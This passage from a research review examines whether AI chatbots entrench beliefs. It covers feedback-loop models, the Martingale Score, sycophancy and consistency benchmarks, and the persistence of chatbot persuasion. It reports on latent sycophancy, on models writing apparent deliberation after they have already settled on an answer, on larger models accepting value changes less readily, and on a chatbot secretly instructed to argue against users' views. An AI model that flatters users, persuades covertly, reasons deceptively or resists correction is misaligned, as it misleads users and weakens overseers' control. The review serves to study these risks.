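Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach the opposite conclusion about speed. In their model, each person gets one piece of evidence about a fixed question at the start and none afterwards. People then repeatedly update their beliefs by averaging the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of a central AI, which trains on everyone's current beliefs. The "learning gap" is the distance between the group's final belief and the average of all the original evidence, which is the best answer available.

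The people belong to a majority and a minority, and each group listens mostly to its own members. If the AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting the two groups in its training data improve learning across the whole range of conditions in the analysis. If it updates too fast, essentially none do, because the AI feeds the majority's excess influence back to everyone. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its fair share of the training weight is two-thirds. In that case, if both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% always makes the learning gap worse than it would be without AI. In a version with two topics, learning improves on both when each topic has its own AI that learns from the people who know about it.

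The disagreement comes from what users know. Learning faster from users is useful when their beliefs contain new information about a changing world, and harmful when those beliefs mostly repeat what the AI told them. A benchmark should test which case applies before it rewards or penalises a model for responding to its users.

### What if people stop gathering evidence?

All of these models treat people's ability to learn for themselves as fixed, but *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, ICML 2026) lets it decline. Its model tracks three quantities: human cognitive ability (*H*), the quality of the shared stock of data (*Q*) and the capability of AI models (*M*). Greater human ability improves the data, and better data improves the AI models. People hand over a share *u* of their thinking to those models. A larger *u* makes human ability decay more and adds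 more AI-generated material to the data, which lowers the data's quality.

Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. With low reliance, all three quantities grow together. With moderate reliance and outside help, such as education and careful data selection, the system settles at an acceptable but fragile level. With high reliance and too little help, human ability and data quality fall, and the models stabilise at low diversity.

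Wu and colleagues also say there is a critical level of reliance at which the good equilibrium becomes unstable and the system declines. The printed equations don't support this. If reliance, *u*, is fixed at any value above zero, the equations are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is always stable. Human ability settles at (*a*(1 − *u*) + *r*)/(*bu*), where *a* and *b* are the rates of growth and decay and *r* is outside help. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and no outside help, ability settles at 4 when people hand over a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half and 0.25 when they hand over four-fifths. Ability falls steeply as reliance rises, but there is no tipping point. In their simulation, Wu and colleagues mark the critical level where the curve for data quality changes most sharply.

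Wu and colleagues offer their model as a conceptual framework and have not fitted it to data, but it is still a useful addition. If relying on language models makes people worse at gathering evidence, the supply of independent evidence shrinks while the echo grows. A study that treated that supply as constant would then underestimate the risk of lock-in.

### Which quantities are worth measuring?

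A benchmark needs to measure users' trust (λ2) and the model's responsiveness (λ1) together, because the threshold depends on their product. With 100 users and trust of 0.5, the system is well below the threshold if λ1 is 0.01 (100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5) and well above it if λ1 is 0.05 (100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5). To measure λ2, a researcher would have to give people evidence of known strength, have the chatbot contradict it and see how far they move, as in the example of the user who moves halfway. Asking people whether they trust chatbots wouldn't give this value.

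*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) separates three kinds of responsiveness: adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information about a user, and changing the model's parameters. The first two could lock an individual user into a false belief, but that belief normally reaches other users only through parameter changes. Törnberg and colleagues measured this third kind in their main experiment. Copies of a model trained on opposing political feedback disagreed on 12% to 41% of new questions, depending on the model. With gentler training, the figure was below 4% for both models they tested that way. Responsiveness therefore depends heavily on the training method, which companies seldom disclose in detail.

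Independent evidence is harder to measure. Counting the AI-generated text in a training set would miss much of the problem, because some of the human-written text comes from people who have absorbed a chatbot's views. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes this point by comparing the loop with model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. Developers can limit model collapse by filtering out synthetic text and keeping older data, but neither step makes the people who write new text independent again. To find out what people would have believed without the chatbot, a study needs a control group that doesn't use it.

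Diversity is the easiest of the four to track, and Qiu and colleagues also measure it in real ChatGPT conversations. But it isn't enough on its own, because in their equations users' beliefs converge both above and below the threshold, and below it they converge on the truth. Diversity can also stay high if people get stuck in opposing camps. Törnberg and colleagues describe how chatbots might contribute to this if Democrats and Republicans choose different ones, each chatbot learns from its own users, and the chatbots grow less alike.

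A more direct sign of lock-in is that new evidence stops having an effect. The Google DeepMind paper measures something similar in a simulation that changes the world suddenly and counts the steps until users are doing 90% as well as before. Recovery takes much longer when the assistant has a strong influence and learns slowly. An experiment with people could give chatbot users and a control group the same strong evidence against one of their beliefs, and time how long each group takes to reach the confidence the evidence supports. In the Bayesian model, a group below the threshold would eventually reach that confidence, but a group far enough above it never would.

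## Can entrenchment be measured in the model alone, without human subjects?

An experiment that times how people respond to new evidence needs volunteers, money and weeks or months. A test of the model alone needs only access to the model, so a developer could repeat it on every new version. The most developed test of this kind is the Martingale Score, which measures whether a model's reasoning tends to strengthen whatever opinion the model started with. Two of the score's inventors also co-wrote *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

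### How the Martingale Score works

Suppose someone thinks a bill has an 80% chance of passing, and expects to be at 86% after an hour's thought. Then they already have a reason to be at 86% now. A rational reasoner may expect to change their mind, even by a lot, but can't predict in which direction, because the possible rises and falls must balance on average. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. In symbols, for every starting belief *p*:

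E[Δ*b* | *b*prior = *p*] = 0

Here *b*prior is the belief before reasoning, and Δ*b* is the belief afterwards minus the belief before. To test for this property, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line through a model's answers to many questions:

Δ*b* = β1 × *b*prior + β0 + ε

The slope, β1, is the Martingale Score. β0 is any drift common to all the questions, and ε is the remaining error. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move away from the extremes.

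For example, suppose a model starts at 0.8 on half the questions and ends at 0.86 on average. On the other half, it starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.14 on average. The average changes are +0.06 and −0.06, and the starting points are 0.6 apart, so the slope is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. The bias shows only across many questions, because good arguments might justify any single change. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answers, so the test also works on moral and political questions.

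### What He and colleagues found

The study used three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView for others to challenge, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews from OpenReview. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. All six have since been superseded. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step. The study cost about $1,500.

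With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. If a slope of 0.1 applied at every step and pushed beliefs away from 0.5, a belief of 0.80 would reach 0.98 after five steps.

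Debate gave mixed results. He et al. conclude that it reduces entrenchment overall, and most of its scores on forecasts were slightly negative. But on conference papers, debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

One of the instructions told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should raise the score if the measure works. The instruction generally raised scores on forecasts, but on conference papers three of the six models had negative scores, the only ones among the 54. Either the instruction had an unexpected effect on those models, or the score doesn't work well on that task.

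He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one worse than 0.25. Conference papers showed no such link, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy. The evidence that a high Martingale Score means worse reasoning therefore comes only from forecasts, where entrenchment was mildest. Accuracy can't be checked on r/ChangeMyView, where entrenchment was strongest, because the questions there have no agreed answers.

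### What can distort the score

The score depends on how well a reader can infer a model's beliefs from its text. GPT-4o was told to give its own view of the question, as an independent observer, after each step, so strictly speaking the score measures how the reasoning changes a reader's view. Two people who did the same task mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each rated only about 20 questions.

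A model that is sure of its answer from the start may still open with balanced remarks. Suppose its belief is 0.86 throughout but the reader takes the opening to mean 0.8, and on other questions the reader takes a steady 0.14 to be 0.2. The score would be 0.2 even though the model's belief never changed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) suggests this could happen, since it describes models that keep writing out apparent deliberation after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can detect this from the models' internal activity.

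A positive slope can also be an improvement. If events that a model first rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, reasoning that moves its estimate up towards 90% makes its forecasts more accurate.

Random error in reading the starting belief has the opposite effect. When a reading is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, so the belief seems to fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that this makes even a perfectly rational reasoner seem to overreact to evidence. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true starting beliefs and 0.1 for independent reading errors, the rational reasoner's score is −0.1²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2. This is as large as the entrenchment in the example above, but with the opposite sign. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and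 colleagues found, and it may have hidden part of the effect.

The most serious problem for measuring lock-in risk is that a model gets a perfect score if its beliefs never change. If its belief stays the same even after strong contrary evidence, Δ*b* is always zero and so is the slope. Yet a belief that no evidence can change is the clearest case of entrenchment. The slope also misses a model that drifts towards "yes" by the same amount on every question, although β0 would reveal this.

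Even a genuine tendency to strengthen beliefs may have more than one cause. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how distrust can produce it: evidence against someone's view makes them doubt the source, so they discount the evidence. Whether this is unreasonable depends on how reliable the source is, which the slope doesn't measure.

### What happens when new evidence arrives?

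He and colleagues mostly studied models thinking on their own and left the search for outside evidence to future work. Akke and colleagues studied that search by having five newer models choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, see the results and choose again. After correcting for random error, they found negative slopes throughout, meaning that the models overreacted to new results. The overreaction was strongest for the first batch and occurred even when the prompt left out all the chemistry.

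*DERELAB* (2026), by contrast, found confirmation bias when it gave models logic problems in which later facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Sometimes a model correctly identified how a new fact affected the conclusion but still gave an answer that didn't fit. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a benchmark that included only one of them would give a misleading picture of the model.

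*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) gets a cleaner baseline by asking the model each question first without reasoning, then again with full reasoning. The model often gave the same wrong answer both times. This might be entrenchment, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would also make the same mistake twice.

A test for stubbornness has to give the model evidence of known strength and check whether its confidence shifts as much as Bayes' rule requires. This takes as few resources as the Martingale Score and measures something closer to entrenchment. However, it works best with artificial problems, because nobody knows exactly how much a real political argument should shift anyone's confidence.

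### Does a model's reasoning bend towards the user's view?

A model could be open-minded about its own first guess and still adopt the user's. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, includes a test for this. The model gets a question with two possible answers, where the false one is easier to justify. In one version, the user mentions leaning towards the false answer but gives no reasons. The models reasoned worse in this version, even though they had learned nothing new about the question and so should rationally have done just as well. They were also less likely to mention the less obvious considerations for the true answer. The post calls this latent sycophancy, because the bias affects what the model works out as well as what it tells the user. However, the models may have thought of those considerations without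 writing them down.

*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, MLSys 2026) uses a similar comparison. It presents each question to the model neutrally and again with a false answer backed by an authority. It then calculates the shift in confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, so no one has to interpret the model's text.

The neutral version is essential because models' opinions can be very unstable, and without it a researcher would attribute to persuasion changes that would have happened anyway. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked small models for their stance on a controversial claim, tried to persuade them of the opposite, and then asked again, immediately and after eight unrelated questions. With no persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1 Nano still changed its stance about 80% of the time. One small Llama model held on to a changed stance more often without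 any tactic (87% of trials) than with any of the five tactics (66% to 81%).

Latent sycophancy is one of seven failures of truth-seeking in the forum post. The others are:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding conclusions that might offend someone
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias, measured with the Martingale Score
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to be wrong

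The project found a potentially usable measure for six of the seven. For hidden confusion, inoffensiveness and common wisdom, it used an AI judge whose ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with a human's. For consistency, it measured how well a second model could predict one of the tested model's answers from its answers to other questions. The vagueness test, which checked whether a model's claims helped a second model predict facts found on the web, failed because the results depended too much on the choice of second model. A companion post from January 2026, *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, releases the code so other researchers can run the tests.

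Improvement on one measure rarely carried over to another. About half the time, training models on one measure either didn't help or hurt their results on another. The few clear successes were within a single subject area. For example, training models to forecast accurately also made their forecasts more consistent. In a separate comparison, the instructions that helped models forecast events were no better than others at helping them judge papers.

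This is a good reason to report each result separately, because an average would hide when a model resists its own first impressions but gives in to the user's. It doesn't prove that the measures would rank existing models differently, since two abilities can be correlated across models even if training one doesn't improve the other.

### Why a consistent model can still be a stubborn one

Other benchmarks give higher scores for stability. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) took about 115,000 controversies from Wikipedia and wrote two requests for each. One might ask the model to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other why they are a necessary part of economic development. An AI judge rates how well the two answers agree, from −2 to 2, and the benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. If the model refuses both requests, the pair counts as full agreement,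 and if it refuses only one, the pair gets the midpoint score.

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 69, but refused 30% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and refused only 7%, while GPT-4o scored 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. The AI judge gave only 82 to a set of consistent answers that people rated at 99, so the top of the scale is hard to reach.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while holding values that many people would reject. It can also score well by being impossible to persuade. The two requests differ in wording and contain no new evidence, so a model should give compatible answers to both. If researchers showed the model a large new study of wages and injuries in sweatshops, it should be able to change its answer. A lock-in benchmark needs to test both consistency across wordings and response to evidence, because a dogmatic model would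 pass the first test and fail the second.

It also isn't clear whether a low or a high VAL-Bench score is worse for lock-in. A low-scoring model argues for whichever side the user names, which could harden opinions in opposing camps. A high-scoring model gives everyone roughly the same view, which could make opinions less diverse if many people rely on it.

### Do models' own values harden as they advance?

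*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (Amaral and Aschheim, 2025) proposes that as models approach human-level general ability, they will stop imitating whatever character a user requests and settle into a stable identity that is hard to change. This is lock-in of the model, not of society, but it could contribute to societal lock-in if a widely used model held a mistaken value that its developers couldn't train out, and later models inherited it.

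Amaral and Aschheim's own experiments are only weak evidence for the hypothesis. They trained four small models to behave like a "cautious scientist" and measured how steady each model's refusals were under different prompts. In one model, steadiness rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, but drifted back towards its starting level by step 75. In another it rose from 17% to over 80%, partly because the model added more disclaimers. The measure is also ambiguous, since a model that never refuses is as steady as one that always refuses. The experiments show that training can change a small model's behaviour quickly, but not that values harden by themselves as models become more capable, which Amaral and Aschheim list as a prediction still to be tested.

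*Utility Engineering* (2025) has more direct evidence on the effect of model size. It inferred models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes, then measured their acceptance of future reversals of those preferences. Larger models showed less acceptance of big changes to their values. But these were answers to hypothetical questions, and the paper doesn't claim that current models actively resist change.

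That research also reported that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing seven versions of an outcome, from least to most attractive, and offering models a choice between each version and the same set of alternatives. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. Without reasoning, the full-size GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases, compared with 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. With reasoning, the figures rose to 59% and 74%, so within this family reasoning mattered more than size. The standard is strict, since one small dip in how often a better version is chosen counts as a failure, but it applies equally to both models.

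*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), an overview of this research, adds that developers increasingly train for consistency directly, but models' characters still drift during long conversations. So there is some evidence that models' preferences become more organised, but little that they become fixed. A good test of how fixed they are would measure how much retraining it takes to reverse a particular value, and whether this amount grows with each generation of models.

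### From models to their users

These tests can show whether a model strengthens its own first opinion, whether its reasoning gets worse when a user takes sides, and whether a new version is better or worse than the last. But they provide no evidence about whether people's beliefs become entrenched. Many users read only the final answer, not the reasoning. A model with a Martingale Score of zero could also flatter its users, which has its own effects on them.

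The same regression could also be applied to people. Researchers would ask volunteers how confident they are in various claims, let them discuss the claims with a chatbot and ask again. They would also need a control group that thinks about the claims without a chatbot, because people tend to reinforce their own beliefs anyway. If the slope were 0.15 with the chatbot and 0.05 without it, the chatbot would account for the difference of 0.10. Random error in people's answers would lower both slopes by about the same amount, so it would distort the difference less than it would distort either slope alone. But the result would cover only changes during the conversation, and a belief that hardened in twenty minutes might soften again by the following week.

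## How long does a model's influence on a person last, and does it occur in ordinary use?

To learn whether a chatbot's influence lasts, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks or months later. Several teams have done this, mostly with political opinions. Their follow-up surveys show whether people still hold the new view (persistence), but not whether they have become harder to persuade (entrenchment). In most of these studies, the researchers also paid people to have a persuasive conversation, so the results don't show how often such conversations happen when people use chatbots for their own purposes.

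### The retention ratio

The retention ratio is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, measured in the same people. A ratio of 1 means the effect hasn't faded, and 0 means it has disappeared.

Both effects have to be measured against a control group, because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. The drift was large in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025). Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group talked to a chatbot that argued against the myth each person believed most strongly. A second group read a textbook-style passage against it, and a control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated.

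Among people who answered every survey, average belief in the chatbot group fell from 91 points out of 100 to 52 on the day, and was at 57 two months later. In the control group, it fell from 89 to 85 on the day and to 75 after two months. Subtracting the control group's change leaves an effect of 35 points on the day and 20 points after two months, which is a retention ratio of 0.58. Without that subtraction, the ratio would be 0.88. Belief in the control group probably fell because the researchers chose the myth each person rated highest, and some of those ratings were high by chance and came down when the person answered again.

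Researchers also have to calculate both effects in the ratio from the same people, because those who return for a follow-up may not be typical. Suppose a chatbot permanently shifts half its users by 20 points and has no effect on the other half, so the average effect is 10 points. If only the first half answer the follow-up survey, the measured later effect is 20 points and the ratio is 2, although nobody's opinion has changed since the conversation. Researchers can avoid this by recalculating the immediate effect for only the people who came back.

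### What is left after one month and after ten

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model that tried to persuade them to take a particular position. A month later, the researchers recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

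*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Support rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale compared with a control group, and was still 0.206 points higher five weeks later. This suggests that roughly 57% of the effect remained, but the estimate is approximate because only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered the follow-up.

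*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders ranging from crowd workers to world champion debaters. Each participant had a text conversation about one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

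The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, with both figures calculated from the same conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that remained could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, though they did check that dropouts could not explain the models' lead over people.

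The shift is small, but it lasted for months, which makes it hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. In a separate experiment by the same team, Claude was far better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. But when the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

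These studies don't suggest that changes in opinion last longer when a model causes them. Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a video of a teacher arguing for lower fees, and 56% of its effect remained after five weeks, almost the same share as for the chatbot. In the ten-month study, 14% of the models' initial effect remained, compared with 5% for humans, but both figures are uncertain. Most of the models' later advantage came from having shifted participants further at the start.

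### Studies in which nothing faded, or nearly everything did

Two experiments found no decay, but both followed up after only two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to shift some of the ratings, and a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

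The effect persisted at the follow-up but did not grow, although Teng and colleagues report that it grew stronger. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that drift gives an effect of 0.47 points both times. In the overall comparison, the chatbot's influence on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

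A chatbot can also have a lasting effect that works against entrenchment. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested a guided conversation designed to make people more aware that their beliefs might be wrong. Among 400 participants, humility rose by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared with a control group, and the retention ratio after 14 days was 1.02. The ratio is imprecise even with this many people, since the confidence interval for the change between the two surveys includes a loss of almost half the effect.

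At the other extreme, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none of the effects of talking to a chatbot lasted a month. 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking to a supposed opponent who agreed with them, and cooler towards their own party after talking to a supposed ally who disagreed. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one difference between the groups was still statistically significant. Those who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw a wider gap between their own position and their party's, by 3.9 points, down from 5.4.

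These outcomes differ from an opinion on college fees. Kim and colleagues measured how people felt about the parties and where they thought the parties stood, which any news story about politics might change again. But a person may go ten months without hearing another argument about a minor policy. The retention ratio therefore depends on what people hear afterwards as well as on the conversation itself.

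Some follow-ups can't be used to calculate what share of an effect lasted. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a role-play in which British participants imagined themselves as refugees raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points on the day. The two-week follow-up was part of a separate experiment with a different design. It found weaker effects in the same direction, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070). The ratio of the two results would reflect differences between the experiments as well as any fading.

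### Fading slows down

Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and much more slowly later. The 2025 study found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after ten months. At a constant rate of decay, an effect that fell to 40% after one month would fall to about 0.01% after ten.

The comparison has weaknesses. The one-month figures are for GPT-4o, while most of the models in the ten-month study were newer, and the participants and policy questions also differed. A single study that surveyed the same people after a week, a month, six months and a year would give much better evidence of how long the influence lasts.

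The shape of the decay curve matters a great deal for lock-in, because the existing data are consistent with both a lasting change in opinion and almost none. Suppose that 14% of every shift is permanent and the rest fades, with 40% of the total left after a month. Then 14% is still there after fifty years. The effect could instead follow a power law, in which fading keeps slowing but never stops. One such curve, (1 + *t*)^−1.32 with *t* in months, also passes through 40% after one month. It gives 4% after ten months, which is within the study's margin of error, and 0.02% after fifty years.

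### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

All of these experiments start with a conversation that the researchers arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built their own chatbot service, similar to ChatGPT, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

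- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

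Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The topic, basic income, was meant to favour persuasion, since few Americans have firm views on it and it connects easily to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

Even so, the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

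After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or 3.4% of the normal spread of answers between people, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. For a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 1 percentage point from the hidden instruction and 21 points from the open conversation.

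### Why was the hidden effect so small?

Low exposure only partly explains why the average effect was so small. If the instruction had no effect on the 40% of people who never saw a mention of basic income, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 SD. That assumption is reasonable, but it could be wrong if the instruction also slanted answers that never named basic income.

In a stricter version of this calculation, Velez and colleagues counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, because it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. This estimate and the previous one are both less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

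The hidden arguments were also much shorter. In a typical conversation with a hidden argument, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Seeing more arguments did not seem to make up for their shorter length. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to insert an argument. The top third saw more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more.

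Fading probably explains another part of the gap, and it makes the tenfold comparison somewhat misleading. The survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by then. If the open conversation's effect faded like those in the 2025 British study, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month. Participants whose conversations gave the model an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before the survey showed an effect of 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because participants' own choice of topics determined who was in this group, but it is consistent with an effect that wears off within days.

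The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect persisted.

### The social media experiment

The same project does contain one good record of an effect fading. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 4,423 participants one of two versions of the chatbot for about a week. One argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media, so the result depended almost entirely on how well the argument worked. They asked the same five questions in six later surveys.

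| Time since the first survey | Effect (SD) | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0.17 | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.06 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.07 | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.08 | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.06 | 35% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 | 16% |

The effect is clearly above zero after three weeks but not after nine. Each effect has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, so the small rises and falls in between mean little. The shares are also not strict retention ratios, because somewhat different people answered each survey. A constant rate of fading would fit these data alone fairly well, since losing 42% of the remaining effect every three weeks would leave 20% after nine weeks. Only the ten-month study makes it look likely that the fading slows over time.

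The effect faded at different speeds on different questions. Participants who had heard the favourable case were less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and by about 0.10 SD eight weeks later. The effect on whether they thought social media does more good than harm started at only 0.07 SD and soon became undetectable. Participants may have retained a claim about what experts think for longer than an overall opinion, although with five questions this difference could be due to chance. A test that combined the questions into one score would miss any such difference.

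### Reach, dose, effect and retention

A persuasive chatbot changes nothing if nobody discusses the subject with it. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who separated receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message. For a whole population, and allowing for time, the average lasting shift is roughly a product of four quantities:

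average lasting shift = reach × dose × effect × retention

Reach is the share of people who encounter the argument. Dose is how many times each of them encounters it, effect is the immediate shift each time, and retention is the share of that shift that remains later. Because these four quantities are multiplied together, a low value for any one keeps the total low even if the others are high.

The basic income experiment gives rough values. Reach was 0.60, and the chatbot mentioned basic income about 2.2 times per participant, or 3.7 times per person reached. The observed effect was 0.034 SD, so each mention must have contributed about 0.015 SD by the time of the survey, a figure that combines effect and retention. The open conversation had a far larger effect, 0.36 SD, but its reach in ordinary use might be tiny. If it reached fewer than about 9% of users, its same-day effect, averaged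 across all users, would be smaller than the hidden instruction's 0.034 SD (0.09 × 0.36 = 0.032).

It is unclear how many people would choose to have such a conversation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations were about elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a small share can be many people.

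The simple product treats repeated exposures as if they all happened at once. In reality, new shifts arrive while old ones fade. Suppose a chatbot shifts someone by an amount *s* every month, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives from each month to the next. The total right after each new shift approaches

*s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *r*)

If 40% of the shift survives each month, the total levels off at 1.7 times a single month's shift, or at 5.6 times if 82% survives. If part of every shift is permanent, the total keeps growing until the person's opinion can't move any further or they stop listening. An effect that fades within weeks could therefore still hold an opinion in place for years, as long as the person keeps using the chatbot. A retention ratio doesn't capture this, because it measures what happens after the exposure stops.

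There is little evidence on whether repeated influence builds up like this. In the basic income experiment, seven weekly surveys showed no growing effect, but their margins of error were about as large as the final effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who checked true and false claims with a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot corrected their mistakes in every session and may have become more persuasive over the weeks. But when they judged new claims without it later in each session, they became steadily less accurate. This decline is closer to growing dependence than to a lasting belief, and a study that tracked only one opinion would not detect it.

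Familiarity might increase the effect of each exposure, since people may trust an assistant that knows them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice daily for five days. Those with personalised versions came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and what information they shared, but these differences do not measure persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each participant, the models' persuasive effect rose by less than half a percentage point on average. The participants had no history with the model, though, so the result provides little evidence about an assistant that someone has used for a year.

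### Is the field experiment reassuring?

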